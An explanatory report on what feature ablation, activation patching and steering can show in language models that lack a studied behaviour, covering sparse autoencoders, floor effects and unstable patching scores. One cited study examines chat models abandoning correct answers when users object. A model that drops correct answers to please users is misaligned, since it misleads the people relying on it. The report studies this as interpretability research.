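# What feature ablation, activation patching and steering can show in a model that lacks the behaviour under study

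## What are these tests, and what does it mean for a model to lack a behaviour?

Feature ablation, activation patching and steering are three ways of intervening on a language model while it runs. A researcher picks out something inside the model, such as a pattern that appears when the text names a person the model has no facts about. Ablation removes the pattern, patching replaces it with the pattern from another text, and steering adds more of it. If the output changes, the researcher has some evidence that the pattern helps cause the model's behaviour rather than merely accompanying it. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's outputs by its internal computation.

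Researchers usually start from a behaviour that the model clearly shows, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and look for the parts of the model responsible. The results of these tests are much harder to interpret when the model does not show the behaviour. Researchers still run the tests on such models, often for good practical reasons.

### The model and its features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score, called its logit. A standard formula turns logits into probabilities. The model computes the logits through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, and each layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. The value of the residual stream at one layer and one position is an example of an activation.

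A base model has been trained only to predict the next token of a very large body of text. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical sequence of post-training that follows: supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then optimisation on human feedback, and more recently reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The paper also measures how these stages affect a model's willingness to hold back when a question has no good answer. Post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B mostly held back more often than the base model where they should, except on questions whose context lacked a needed detail. The reinforcement-learning stage on its own made results worse. So post-training can produce a trained distinction, meaning a difference in how the model responds to members and non-members of some category, but it does not do so for every category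 of interest.

The single numbers in an activation seldom have one meaning each. The same artificial neuron may respond to city names, date formats and programming terms. A common explanation is that models pack more concepts than they have dimensions into the same space, along overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling these apart. It is a second network, separate from the model, which learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

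$$a = \sum_j f_j\, d_j + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $d_j$ is the $j$-th direction in the dictionary (also called a "decoder direction"), $f_j$ is the strength of that direction on this token, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, the part of $a$ missing from the dictionary's reconstruction. On any one token, nearly all the $f_j$ are zero. A feature is a direction together with its strength on each token.

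Training an SAE rewards a small reconstruction error and a small number of active features, but not meaningful features. A person or another language model labels each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is strong and guessing what they share. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats an SAE as a proposal for a useful set of coordinates. For example, if two concepts always occur together in the data, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them.

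A researcher who edits one feature and then feeds the SAE's whole reconstruction back into the model also discards the error term $\varepsilon$, and any damage to the output may come from discarding it. A cleaner edit changes only that feature's term in the sum and leaves everything else, including $\varepsilon$, alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, keep the error in place when they delete a reconstruction to see what the model loses.

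### Removing, swapping and adding

Ablation removes a feature from a run. In terms of the equation above, it replaces the feature's activation $f_j$ with some neutral value $c$:

$$a' = a + (c - f_j)\, d_j$$

The neutral value can be zero, the feature's average over a dataset, or its value on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. Zero is easier to justify for SAE features, because they are zero on most tokens. A more drastic form of ablation edits the model's weights so that no component can write along the feature's direction. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method alongside steering to study how models handle unfamiliar names.

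Activation patching needs two runs. The researcher picks two similar prompts, say "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", runs the model on the first and stores its activations, then runs it on the second while overwriting a chosen activation with the stored one. The logits for "Rome" and "Paris" show how far the output has moved. With $m$ for whatever measure of the output the researcher has chosen, the usual score is

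$$\rho = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{destination}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{destination}}}$$

where the source is the run that supplies the activation and the destination is the run that receives it. A score near 1 means that the patch carried over most of the difference between the two runs, and a score near 0 means that it carried over very little. The choice of prompts fixes what the test is about. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre traces how the model handles the landmark, and will pass over any component that responds to both sentences in the same way, such as one that registers that the sentence is in English.

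The researcher can patch a whole activation or a single feature. The formula for patching a feature is the one for ablation, with $c$ taken from the other prompt, so the two methods overlap and papers use the names inconsistently. The result also depends on how the new value is written into the model. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) studied 147 features that a small model, Pythia-70M, uses to match verbs to singular and plural subjects. They tried to set these features to the same values in two ways. Adding the change along the decoder directions reproduced 0.95 of the natural difference between singular and plural. A second method reproduced only 0.80, even though it matched the requested values far more closely when they passed the edited activation back through the SAE. This can happen because later layers take the residual stream as input, not the SAE's feature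 values.

Steering adds a direction while the model runs:

$$a' = a + \alpha\, d_j$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value steers in the opposite direction. In one case study in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, a model had begun to mix Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. Suppressing one strongly active Chinese-language feature stopped the mixing. Unlike patching, steering takes no value from a real run, so the researcher can choose a large $\alpha$. Ferrando and colleagues chose a strength of about twice the length of the residual-stream vector.

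### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour. If the behaviour disappears when the feature is removed, the model needed the feature for it, at least on those prompts. Steering tests whether a feature's direction is sufficient. If adding the direction produces the behaviour, it was enough in that context and at that strength, though Zhao cautions that steering may bypass the computation that would normally have switched the feature on. Patching can test either, depending on which run the activation is copied from. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the original activation was necessary.

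A component can be necessary for an output without being sufficient, and vice versa. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with two toy circuits. In the first, the output needs two components together. Breaking either one breaks the output, so both look necessary, but restoring only one of them in a broken run doesn't restore the output, so neither looks sufficient. In the second, either component can produce the output alone. Restoring one is then enough, but breaking one changes nothing because the other is still there.

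The same split appears in real models. For each of two chat models, Che and Li computed the average difference in activation between questions about entities the model knows and questions about entities it does not, and used it as a direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving a known-entity question the value from an unknown-entity question reproduced 0.89 of the natural difference in how often the model declined to answer, while removing the value from unknown-entity questions eliminated only 0.07 of it. Gemma 2 2B showed the reverse pattern, with 0.27 for the first edit and 0.61 for the second. Someone who ran only one edit on one model could therefore have reached very different conclusions depending on which edit and model they chose.

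### Three ways of lacking a behaviour

This report uses an invented example from here on, and its numbers are also invented. A researcher asks a model questions about real and made-up people. The base model replies "I don't know" to 2% of the questions about each group. After post-training, it gives this reply to 80% of the questions about made-up people and 5% of those about real people. The base model can give the reply, but it lacks the behaviour under study, which is giving it more often for made-up people than for real ones.

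Equal rates like these are compatible with quite different situations inside the model.

**The model does not represent the category.** Nothing in its activations separates real people from made-up ones. A feature that seems to separate them responds to something else, perhaps unusual spelling, that correlates with being made up in this set of questions. This is hard to establish. Zhao points out that a failed search for a clean feature does not prove that the model has no corresponding internal variable, because the researcher may have looked at the wrong layer or used too small a dictionary.

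**The model represents the category but does not act on it.** An appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) gives a small example. The network takes three numbers and has three internal units. The first holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second the sum of all three, and the third a copy of the last number. The output depends only on the second unit, so the first unit has no effect on it, even though anyone inspecting that unit can read off the partial sum perfectly.

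*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) found something like this in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's final activations whether a word began a phrase, with 85% accuracy against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing that information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Erasing fine-grained part of speech lowered accuracy from 94% to 12%, while erasing an equal number of random directions lowered it to 56%. The phrase result does not show that BERT never uses phrase boundaries, because it may have used them in an earlier layer. And when the researchers hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's own training, erasing the phrase information lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points, against 0.3 for random directions. A claim that a model does not act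 on some information therefore applies only to a particular place in the model and a particular output.

**The model acts on the category, but too weakly for the measure to detect.** Suppose a made-up name raises the logit of "I don't know" by two, which multiplies the odds of that reply by about 7.4. If the reply had a probability of 50%, it rises to 88%, an obvious change. If it had a probability of 0.1%, it rises only to 0.7%, and a researcher who counts finished answers to a few hundred questions will probably see no difference. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda warn against measures that change only when a threshold is crossed, such as whether the answer was right. They prefer the difference between two logits, which changes even when the final answer does not. Ablation has a related problem, the floor effect, when the score is already at the bottom of its range.

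The three situations call for different next steps. If the model has no representation of the category, further tests on the feature are a waste of time. If the effect is only weak, a finer measure may show that the model had the behaviour.

### Why anyone tests such a model

One practical reason to run these tests on a base model is that the tools for it already exist. Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) takes a lot of work because each layer needs its own, so most researchers use published ones, which are often for base models. *Qwen-Scope* covers seven Qwen models and trains its SAEs on the base version of six of them. The seventh is an instruction-tuned model with 27 billion parameters. The Gemma Scope SAEs that Ferrando and colleagues used were also trained on base models.

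Researchers also use small models in place of large ones to save compute, but a small model may not show the behaviour, or may show it to a different degree. Ferrando and colleagues found similar patterns in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the most pronounced effects in Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the three. This may not hold for other behaviours.

Sometimes researchers deliberately study a model that has not yet been trained to show the behaviour, to find out whether it already has what the behaviour would need. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features in base Gemma, then tested them in the chat version, which its developers had trained to decline some questions. They wanted to see whether a feature had gained a role during training.

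### Four claims about one feature

Suppose an SAE for the invented base model has a feature that is active mostly on made-up names. A researcher might want to claim any of the following.

- The feature drives the behaviour in this model now: it is the reason, or part of the reason, that the model says "I don't know" more often about made-up people.
- The feature affects the model's outputs in some way, whatever that way may be.
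- The behaviour can be induced through the feature: pushing on it makes the model say "I don't know".
- The feature would drive the behaviour after further training.

The claim that the feature currently drives the behaviour is false by definition in the base model. The model does not say "I don't know" more often about made-up people than about real ones, so there is no such tendency for the feature to drive. We don't need an experiment to reject the claim, and we learn nothing about the feature from an ablation that "fails to reduce" the tendency. But if the rates only appear equal because the difference is small, the behaviour is present and the feature might drive it.

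The other claims remain open whatever the rates are. A feature for unfamiliar names could easily affect how a base model predicts text, for instance by changing how readily the model fills in a birthplace. The feature could even raise the chance of "I don't know" while some other component lowers it by the same amount, since equal rates reflect only the sum of all the influences. An edit might also induce the reply, even if it resembles nothing in the model's ordinary working. The claim about further training concerns a model that does not exist yet. An experiment on the base model can make that claim more or less plausible, but settling it requires doing the training.

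Che and Li draw up a similar list for models that do show the behaviour. They separate association (the feature tracks the concept), control (editing it changes the behaviour), sufficiency (its natural values reproduce the behaviour) and use (the model's own computation depends on it). They express sufficiency and use as fractions, mostly of the natural difference between the two kinds of question, and test them only where that difference is distinguishable from zero. The invented base model has no such difference, so only association and control can be tested. In their view, a study that validates a feature by steering has tested control but neither of the stronger claims, sufficiency and use. Their list also doesn't cover what a feature may come to do later, which is often what someone testing a base model most wants to know.

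## Does finding a feature for a category show that the model makes the distinction?

Suppose the researcher in the invented example finds a feature in the base model that is active on most of the made-up names and few of the real ones. It would be premature to conclude that the model tells made-up people from real ones and go straight to ablating the feature. A feature can closely match a category even if the model does nothing with that category.

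Finding a feature for a category doesn't show that the model uses the distinction. A feature can lower an SAE's reconstruction error by capturing information that has little effect on the output, such as the phrase boundaries that Elazar and colleagues found in BERT. The feature may also represent something that only correlates with the category. For example, a feature for unusual spellings can be active mostly on names that belong to the category. People label features from the texts that activate them, not from their effect on the output, so they could mistake the spelling feature for a feature for the category.

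### How researchers pick a feature

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure for selecting features, then test its results. They were looking for features that represent reasoning, but the steps are much the same for any category.

1. Collect two sets of texts, one with the category and one without. Ma and colleagues used step-by-step solutions to problems for one set and general web text for the other, cut into pieces of 64 tokens.
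2. Run the model on every text and pass the activations at one layer through the SAE, which gives each feature a strength at each token.
3. Reduce these strengths to one number per text. Ma and colleagues took the highest strength at any token.
4. For each feature, measure how far apart the two sets are.
5. Rank the features by this measure and keep the top of the list, in this case the top 100.
6. Label the surviving features.

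The measure in step 4 is Cohen's d, written here as $D_j$ for feature $j$:

$$D_j = \frac{\bar x_j^{\,\text{with}} - \bar x_j^{\,\text{without}}}{s_j}$$

The numerator is the difference between the feature's averages in the two sets, and $s_j$ is the feature's typical spread within a set. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The top 100 features averaged between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and dataset, so they separate the two kinds of text.

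Step 5 would produce 100 features from any two sets of texts, even two drawn at random from the same source. In an SAE with 16,384 features, the size Ma and colleagues used for the Gemma 3 models, about 160 would pass a significance test at the 1% level by chance. Larger samples and stricter thresholds deal with chance results but not with differences in wording, which are real and become more significant as the sample grows. Step 3 adds to the problem because a feature that responds to the single word "therefore" can score as well as one that stays active through a whole argument.

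### SAEs trained on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it can be used to check how much evidence a convincing feature provides. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of base models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of these models. In one version, they redrew every weight from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that the model looks up for each token) and redrew the rest. A third was the model before its first training step. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each embedding, so that no token had a consistent vector.

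To score each feature, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of it from texts that activate it, then used the description to judge whether the feature is active on marked tokens in other texts. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. A randomised network's predictions are nonsense, so it doesn't act on categories like "made-up person", but an SAE can still find features in it that a language model can describe and then recognise.

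Heap and colleagues suspect that much of the structure comes from the text and that random weights largely preserve it, though they don't establish the mechanism. A given word always enters the network as the same vector, even if that vector is random, which is enough for an SAE to learn a feature for the word. In the randomised networks, features responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, whereas in the trained models, features in the later layers responded to an increasingly wide range of tokens. A feature for one word is therefore no evidence that the model has learned anything. A feature that responds to many different words with a shared meaning is better evidence, but the standard scores don't distinguish between the two.

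Some earlier studies did find differences between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues (2023), whose interpretability scores separated trained from random single-layer models, and a study of chess models in which SAEs recovered far more from the trained network than from the random one. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random versions of their own smallest models, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. They argue that useful chess concepts, such as a fork, may not be rare in the data in the way that words are, which would leave a random network with less structure to pass on.

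### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised the SAE instead. An SAE consists of an encoder, which computes each feature's strength from an activation, and a decoder, which is the dictionary of directions. The researchers built three baselines.

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns as usual.
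- **Frozen encoder:** the pattern each feature responds to is random. Only the threshold for responding and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and may move, but only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting point (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The results below are for one common type of SAE at a middle layer of Gemma.

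| SAE | Reconstruction | One-feature classification | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Reconstruction measures the share of the variation in activations that the SAE accounts for. One-feature classification measures the accuracy of a simple classifier using a single feature, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing tests whether swapping feature values can make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. On automated interpretability, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the closest baseline scored 0.87.

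The classification scores matter most here because this test picks a feature by comparing average strengths on texts with and without a concept. The best feature in a dictionary of random directions was almost as accurate as the best feature in a trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of features, since some of the tens of thousands will line up with almost any concept.

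They describe the baselines as matching trained SAEs, which slightly overstates the result. Over 30 comparisons on each measure, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for reconstruction, 21 for classification and 20 for causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the start, while two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could therefore move these directions a long way towards something meaningful. The causal editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that did nothing should score about 0.5. At a later layer of Gemma, every SAE, including the fully trained one, scored between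 0.49 and 0.51, so the scores at that layer don't provide a useful comparison.

The language model in this study was trained, so its activations contained information about the concepts, and even random features can pick up some of it. The results show that a feature can classify texts well without being a unit the model uses, but they don't show that trained SAEs find nothing. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reached a similar conclusion from different evidence. They trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. A researcher who finds a feature in one SAE might therefore not find it in another that differs only in its seed.

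Failing to find a feature for a category doesn't show that the model fails to make the distinction. Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four accounted for about 71% of the variation. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. If a category is rare in text, a model may well represent it even when no SAE feature matches it.

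### Reasoning features that respond to cue words

Ma and colleagues then tested what their top 100 features respond to. The study covers six models, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Most of the models, such as Gemma 3 12B and a version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, can reason step by step, so contrast should find a feature for reasoning in them if it can find one in any model.

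For each feature, they first found the tokens that activated it most strongly and put three of them into ordinary web text, either at the start, scattered through it or in place of other words. They also tried short phrases. A feature for reasoning should hardly react, since adding three words to a web page doesn't make it an example of reasoning. In the 14 combinations in the main text, between 45% and 90% of the features reacted.

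This count is generous because it includes small effects (a $D$ of 0.2 or more) and takes the largest effect over several ways of inserting the words. If we count only large effects (0.8 or more), the range drops to 23–66%, which is still a large share of features for a few words to activate.

Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of the features that hadn't reacted from each combination, 248 in all, and searched for counterexamples. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what a feature might be responding to, wrote texts that fitted the proposal but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning to leave out what it had proposed. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it activated the feature at more than half its highest strength on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted against it if the feature stayed below a twentieth of that strength. After up to ten rounds, none of the 248 qualified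 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of a problem, such as "We are given".

The significance of finding zero out of 248 depends on whether a genuine reasoning feature could have passed. The standard is strict and "reasoning" has many borderline cases, so perhaps no single direction could meet it. Ma and colleagues accept that the information may be spread over many features, or mixed with cue words in one. Their result is evidence against treating individual features chosen by contrast as reasoning features, but it leaves open whether these models represent reasoning.

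Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three features, one at a time, at twice the highest strength each had reached on the reasoning texts. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, stayed at 26.7% with one feature and fell to 20.0% and 10.0% with the others. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. Edits this large can damage a model whatever their direction, so the lower scores are weak evidence about the features, and Ma and colleagues treat the experiment as supplementary.

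The first version of the study, from January 2026, had 20 combinations and five models, and reported that 59–94% of features reacted to inserted words. The later version reports a lower range and uses a better search for counterexamples. The language model now paraphrases the texts that activated the feature most, which changes the wording but keeps the content fixed, instead of writing new reasoning texts that avoid the suspected pattern. The later version also gives a theoretical reason to expect features to respond to cue words. Training penalises the use of many features at once, which favours cue words because they recur in nearly the same form and an SAE can reconstruct them with one feature. Reasoning varies from problem to problem and would need many features.

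### The gap between a feature's label and its effect

Even a feature that tracked its category perfectly might not affect the output as its label suggests. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found this with features labelled as AI self-disclaimers (statements such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings"). They steered each feature in both directions over a range of strengths, instead of at the single strength researchers usually choose to confirm a label.

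In Gemma 2 2B, 97% of the answers to three introspective questions contained a disclaimer. Steering against the disclaimer feature lowered this to 61%, as expected from its label. But all 36 steered answers were also written in the first person plural ("we"), compared with 6% before, which the label gives no reason to expect. The text remained as varied as normal. In Qwen3 1.7B, steering *towards* the disclaimer feature lowered the rate of disclaimers from 88% to 34% and produced musings about contemplation instead. This contradicts the label outright, but the evidence is less clean than in Gemma because most of the steered answers were repetitive and only 12 of 96 passed a check for intact text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also checked the 50 top-ranked Qwen features against a rule they had fixed in advance and found no further coherent example, so it is unclear how common the effect is.

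They found another effect the labels would not predict when they suppressed the Qwen disclaimer feature together with two others, labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder". Some answers to practical requests, such as one for a tomato soup recipe, kept their layout but had meaningless codes where the content should have been. This happened in 7 of 72 answers across all prompts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they added random directions that disturbed the activations equally. Suppressing any one of the three features alone at the same strength left the recipes intact.

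A label, or any other summary of when a feature is active, can't establish what the feature does. Suppose a network has two units that have the same value on every text, and its output depends only on the second. The first unit then predicts the output perfectly, but editing it changes nothing. Ordinary text can't reveal this because the two units never differ on it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove more generally, in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, that activations and outputs recorded on ordinary prompts don't determine the effect of an edit that moves the activations in a direction in which they never varied on those prompts.

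In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a selection method ranked first for this kind of question barely changed the probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd, a much smaller edit, raised it to 0.403. They chose the example after seeing their results, but the pattern held more widely. Across four pairs of model and SAE, they used the correlation between a feature's direction and the output to predict whether an ablation would raise or lower the answer's probability. The prediction was right in only 17–35% of cases. The rate is below 50% mainly because they counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and many features were inactive at the last token, the only one this method used.

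The gradient measures how quickly the output changes as an activation moves, and one backward pass computes it for every feature. Predictions from the gradient were right in 91–97% of cases, but they are only reliable for modest edits. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's highest natural strength, the predictions were far off for most features. Researchers can still use the gradient to check, with little compute, whether an output is sensitive to a feature before they run an ablation.

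### What to show before running an ablation

Ablating a feature to explain how a model treats a category is worthwhile only if the model's outputs depend on the category and the feature tracks the category when the wording is held fixed.

In the invented example, the researcher could hold the wording fixed by making up people out of real names. Exchanging surnames between Albert Einstein and Florence Nightingale gives "Albert Nightingale" and "Florence Einstein". The researcher would do this for the whole list and check that no well-known person has any of the new names. Each first name and surname then appears equally often in both sets, and every full name can go into the same sentence, so unusual spelling can't explain why the feature is stronger on the made-up people. The feature might still respond to any unfamiliar pair of words, so the test should include some pairs that don't name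 people, such as invented street names.

The researcher can use the same names to check the model's outputs. The base model says "I don't know" equally rarely for both groups, but the logit of that reply may still differ between them. Other outputs may differ too. For example, the model may spread its probability over more places after "Florence Einstein was born in" than it does for the real Florence Nightingale. If so, the model does make a distinction, and an ablation can test whether the feature contributes to it.

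If the model's outputs don't differ between the two groups, ablation has no distinction to reduce. So it makes sense to compare the outputs first, since this needs no SAE and may show that the search for a feature can wait.

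## What can ablation and patching show when there is no behaviour to remove or restore?

Ablation and activation patching both measure a change in a contrast. In the invented example, the contrast is between made-up and real people, and its simplest measure is discrimination, the rate of "I don't know" for made-up people minus the rate for real ones. In the post-trained model, discrimination is 80% − 5%, or 75 percentage points. If ablating the feature for made-up names lowered it to 40 points, the feature would account for a good part of the behaviour. In the base model, discrimination is 2% − 2%, or zero, so ablation has no gap to reduce, and patching between the two kinds of question has no difference in behaviour to transfer.

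This is easy to overlook because the code still returns a p-value, a patching score or a change in log-probability, any of which can look like a finding.

### Ablation near the floor

Suppose a researcher asks the base model 200 questions about made-up people and it answers "I don't know" to 4 of them. The researcher then ablates the feature and asks the same questions again. The largest possible reduction is from 4 such replies to 0. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.12 for that reduction. A paired test suits the experiment better because both versions of the model answer the same questions, but it gives 0.125. So no reduction could reach the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researcher could have worked this out before running the ablation. In the post-trained model, a fall from 160 such replies to 120 would have a p-value far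 below 0.001.

This is the floor effect described earlier. More questions help a little. With 300 questions and 6 such replies, eliminating all 6 gives a p-value of about 0.03. But that result would only show a change in how often the base model says "I don't know". To learn anything about the behaviour under study, the researcher has to run the same ablation on questions about real people, where the rate is also 2% and may well fall too. If it does, the discrimination would be zero both before and after the ablation.

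The floor hides only reductions. If the ablation raised the rate for made-up people from 2% to 20%, 200 questions would easily be enough to detect the change. This could happen if the base model already had a tendency to give the reply and the feature was suppressing it. Heimersheim and Nanda mention attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that consistently work against the correct answer, so disrupting them improves performance.

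A similar problem, called a ceiling effect, occurs at the top of the range. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, encountered both problems. GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters, got none of a set of maths problems right. Gemma 2 9B got all of the basic ones right, so the author added harder ones. In GPT-2, the strength of a maths feature predicted whether the answer was correct in only 2 of 12 conditions, compared with 9 of 12 in Gemma. The author labels the GPT-2 result a floor effect. Ablating the features still changed GPT-2's output on maths problems in 4 of the 12 conditions. An ablation that replaces one wrong answer with another is evidence that the feature affects the output, but not that it helps the model do arithmetic.

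Researchers often avoid a floor effect by keeping only cases where the behaviour could occur. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied whether chat models give up a correct answer when the user objects. They kept only questions the model had first answered correctly, because "a model cannot abandon an answer it never held". In Qwen2.5-7B, they ablated the average difference in activation between exchanges where the model gave in and those where it didn't. This reduced the rate of switching to a wrong answer by 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3), or about 27% of the original rate. The original rate must therefore have been around 18%, which left room for a fall. If it had been 2%, the same relative reduction would have been about half a point.

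*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) studies whether a model answers a question or abstains, which is close to the behaviour in the invented example. In ten models, it removes the components that seem to favour one or the other, and counts how many of 1,500 test cases flip from abstaining to answering or the reverse. Only cases in which the model originally abstained can flip to answering, and in the invented base model there would be about 30 of those.

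### Patching without a difference to carry over

Researchers usually call the run that shows the behaviour "clean" and the other run "corrupted". The patching score introduced earlier divides the shift that a patch causes by the difference between these two runs. The score is still in common use. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies it to both logit differences and log-probabilities, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports it as a percentage. A high score means that the patch restored the behaviour only if the difference between the runs is large compared with the small disturbances that any patch causes.

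Let $m$ be the logit of "I don't know" minus the logit of an ordinary answer, so that zero means the model finds them equally likely. The invented models might then have these values:

| | Post-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up person (clean) | 3.0 | −4.0 |
| Real person (corrupted) | −2.0 | −4.1 |
| Difference between the two | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Score if a patch shifts the corrupted run by 0.2 | 0.04 | 2.0 |

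A shift of 0.2 in the logit difference could come from something trivial, such as one name being a token longer than the other. In the post-trained model this shift scores 0.04, and the researcher would rightly ignore it. In the base model it scores 2.0, as if the patch had restored the behaviour twice over, although the logit difference has only moved from −4.1 to −3.9. If the two replies being compared were the only possible ones, the probability of "I don't know" would have risen from 1.6% to 2.0%.

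Averaging over many pairs of names can make this worse. The difference will be 0.1 for some pairs, −0.1 for others and 0.01 for a few, so the same shift scores 2, −2 or 20, and the pairs with the smallest differences dominate the average. In the extreme case, where the numerator and denominator are independent and both follow a bell curve around zero, the ratio has no mean, so the average would not converge however many pairs were tested.

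*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) applies patching to models that score whether two passages have the same authors. Some of the models produced scores so close together that tiny changes became enormous percentages. The researchers therefore switched to a measure that only checks whether the patched model still ranks the passage by the same authors above the other one. They also excluded the cases that the unpatched model ranked wrongly, which left between 28 and 33 of 50 cases in the hardest group.

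Leaving out cases in this way is reasonable for a model that gets most of them right. In a base model with no real contrast, about half the name pairs would fall in the expected order by chance. If the researcher kept only those pairs, there would be an apparent difference between made-up and real people, but it would be noise.

Replacing zero denominators in the code doesn't solve the problem either. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies how a non-transformer language model identifies who receives something in a sentence, replaces a denominator of exactly zero with 1. A denominator of 0.1 is left unchanged, so the score in the example is still 2.0. Reporting the raw shift alongside the score is safer, because 0.2 is the same small change in either model. Kulumba and colleagues also report the average raw change for each layer.

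Patching in either direction needs a clean run that shows the behaviour. In the post-trained model, a restoring patch (clean into corrupted, or "denoising") might make the model say "I don't know" about Albert Einstein, and a disrupting patch (corrupted into clean, or "noising") might make it invent a birthplace for Albert Nightingale. In the base model, both runs give an ordinary answer, so there is no behaviour to restore or disrupt.

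Even a perfect score isn't always informative. If the researcher copies the whole residual stream at the last token after the final layer, the model has to produce the source run's output, so the score is exactly 1 whether the difference between the runs is 5.0 or 0.1. More generally, an activation from the clean run already contains the effects of earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", even though the circuit normally depends on the head as well. Patches that disrupt the behaviour can be used to identify both the head and the neuron.

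### A model that can copy but cannot add

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tests what ablation shows in a model that has one ability and lacks another, using GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads across 12 layers. In the copying task, the prompt contains four random words, a full stop, and the first three words again, and the correct continuation is the fourth word. The arithmetic task has prompts such as "Q: 7+5=", with numbers from 1 to 20. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of 200 copying examples and 0.0% of 200 sums right.

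Accuracy is therefore a poor measure on both tasks. No ablation could lower it on arithmetic, where it is already zero, and on copying an ablation could make the model much less confident without changing its top choice. Huang's confidence interval of 0.0% to 0.0% also understates the uncertainty in the arithmetic score, because it comes from resampling 200 wrong answers, which always gives zero. An exact interval would go up to about 1.8%.

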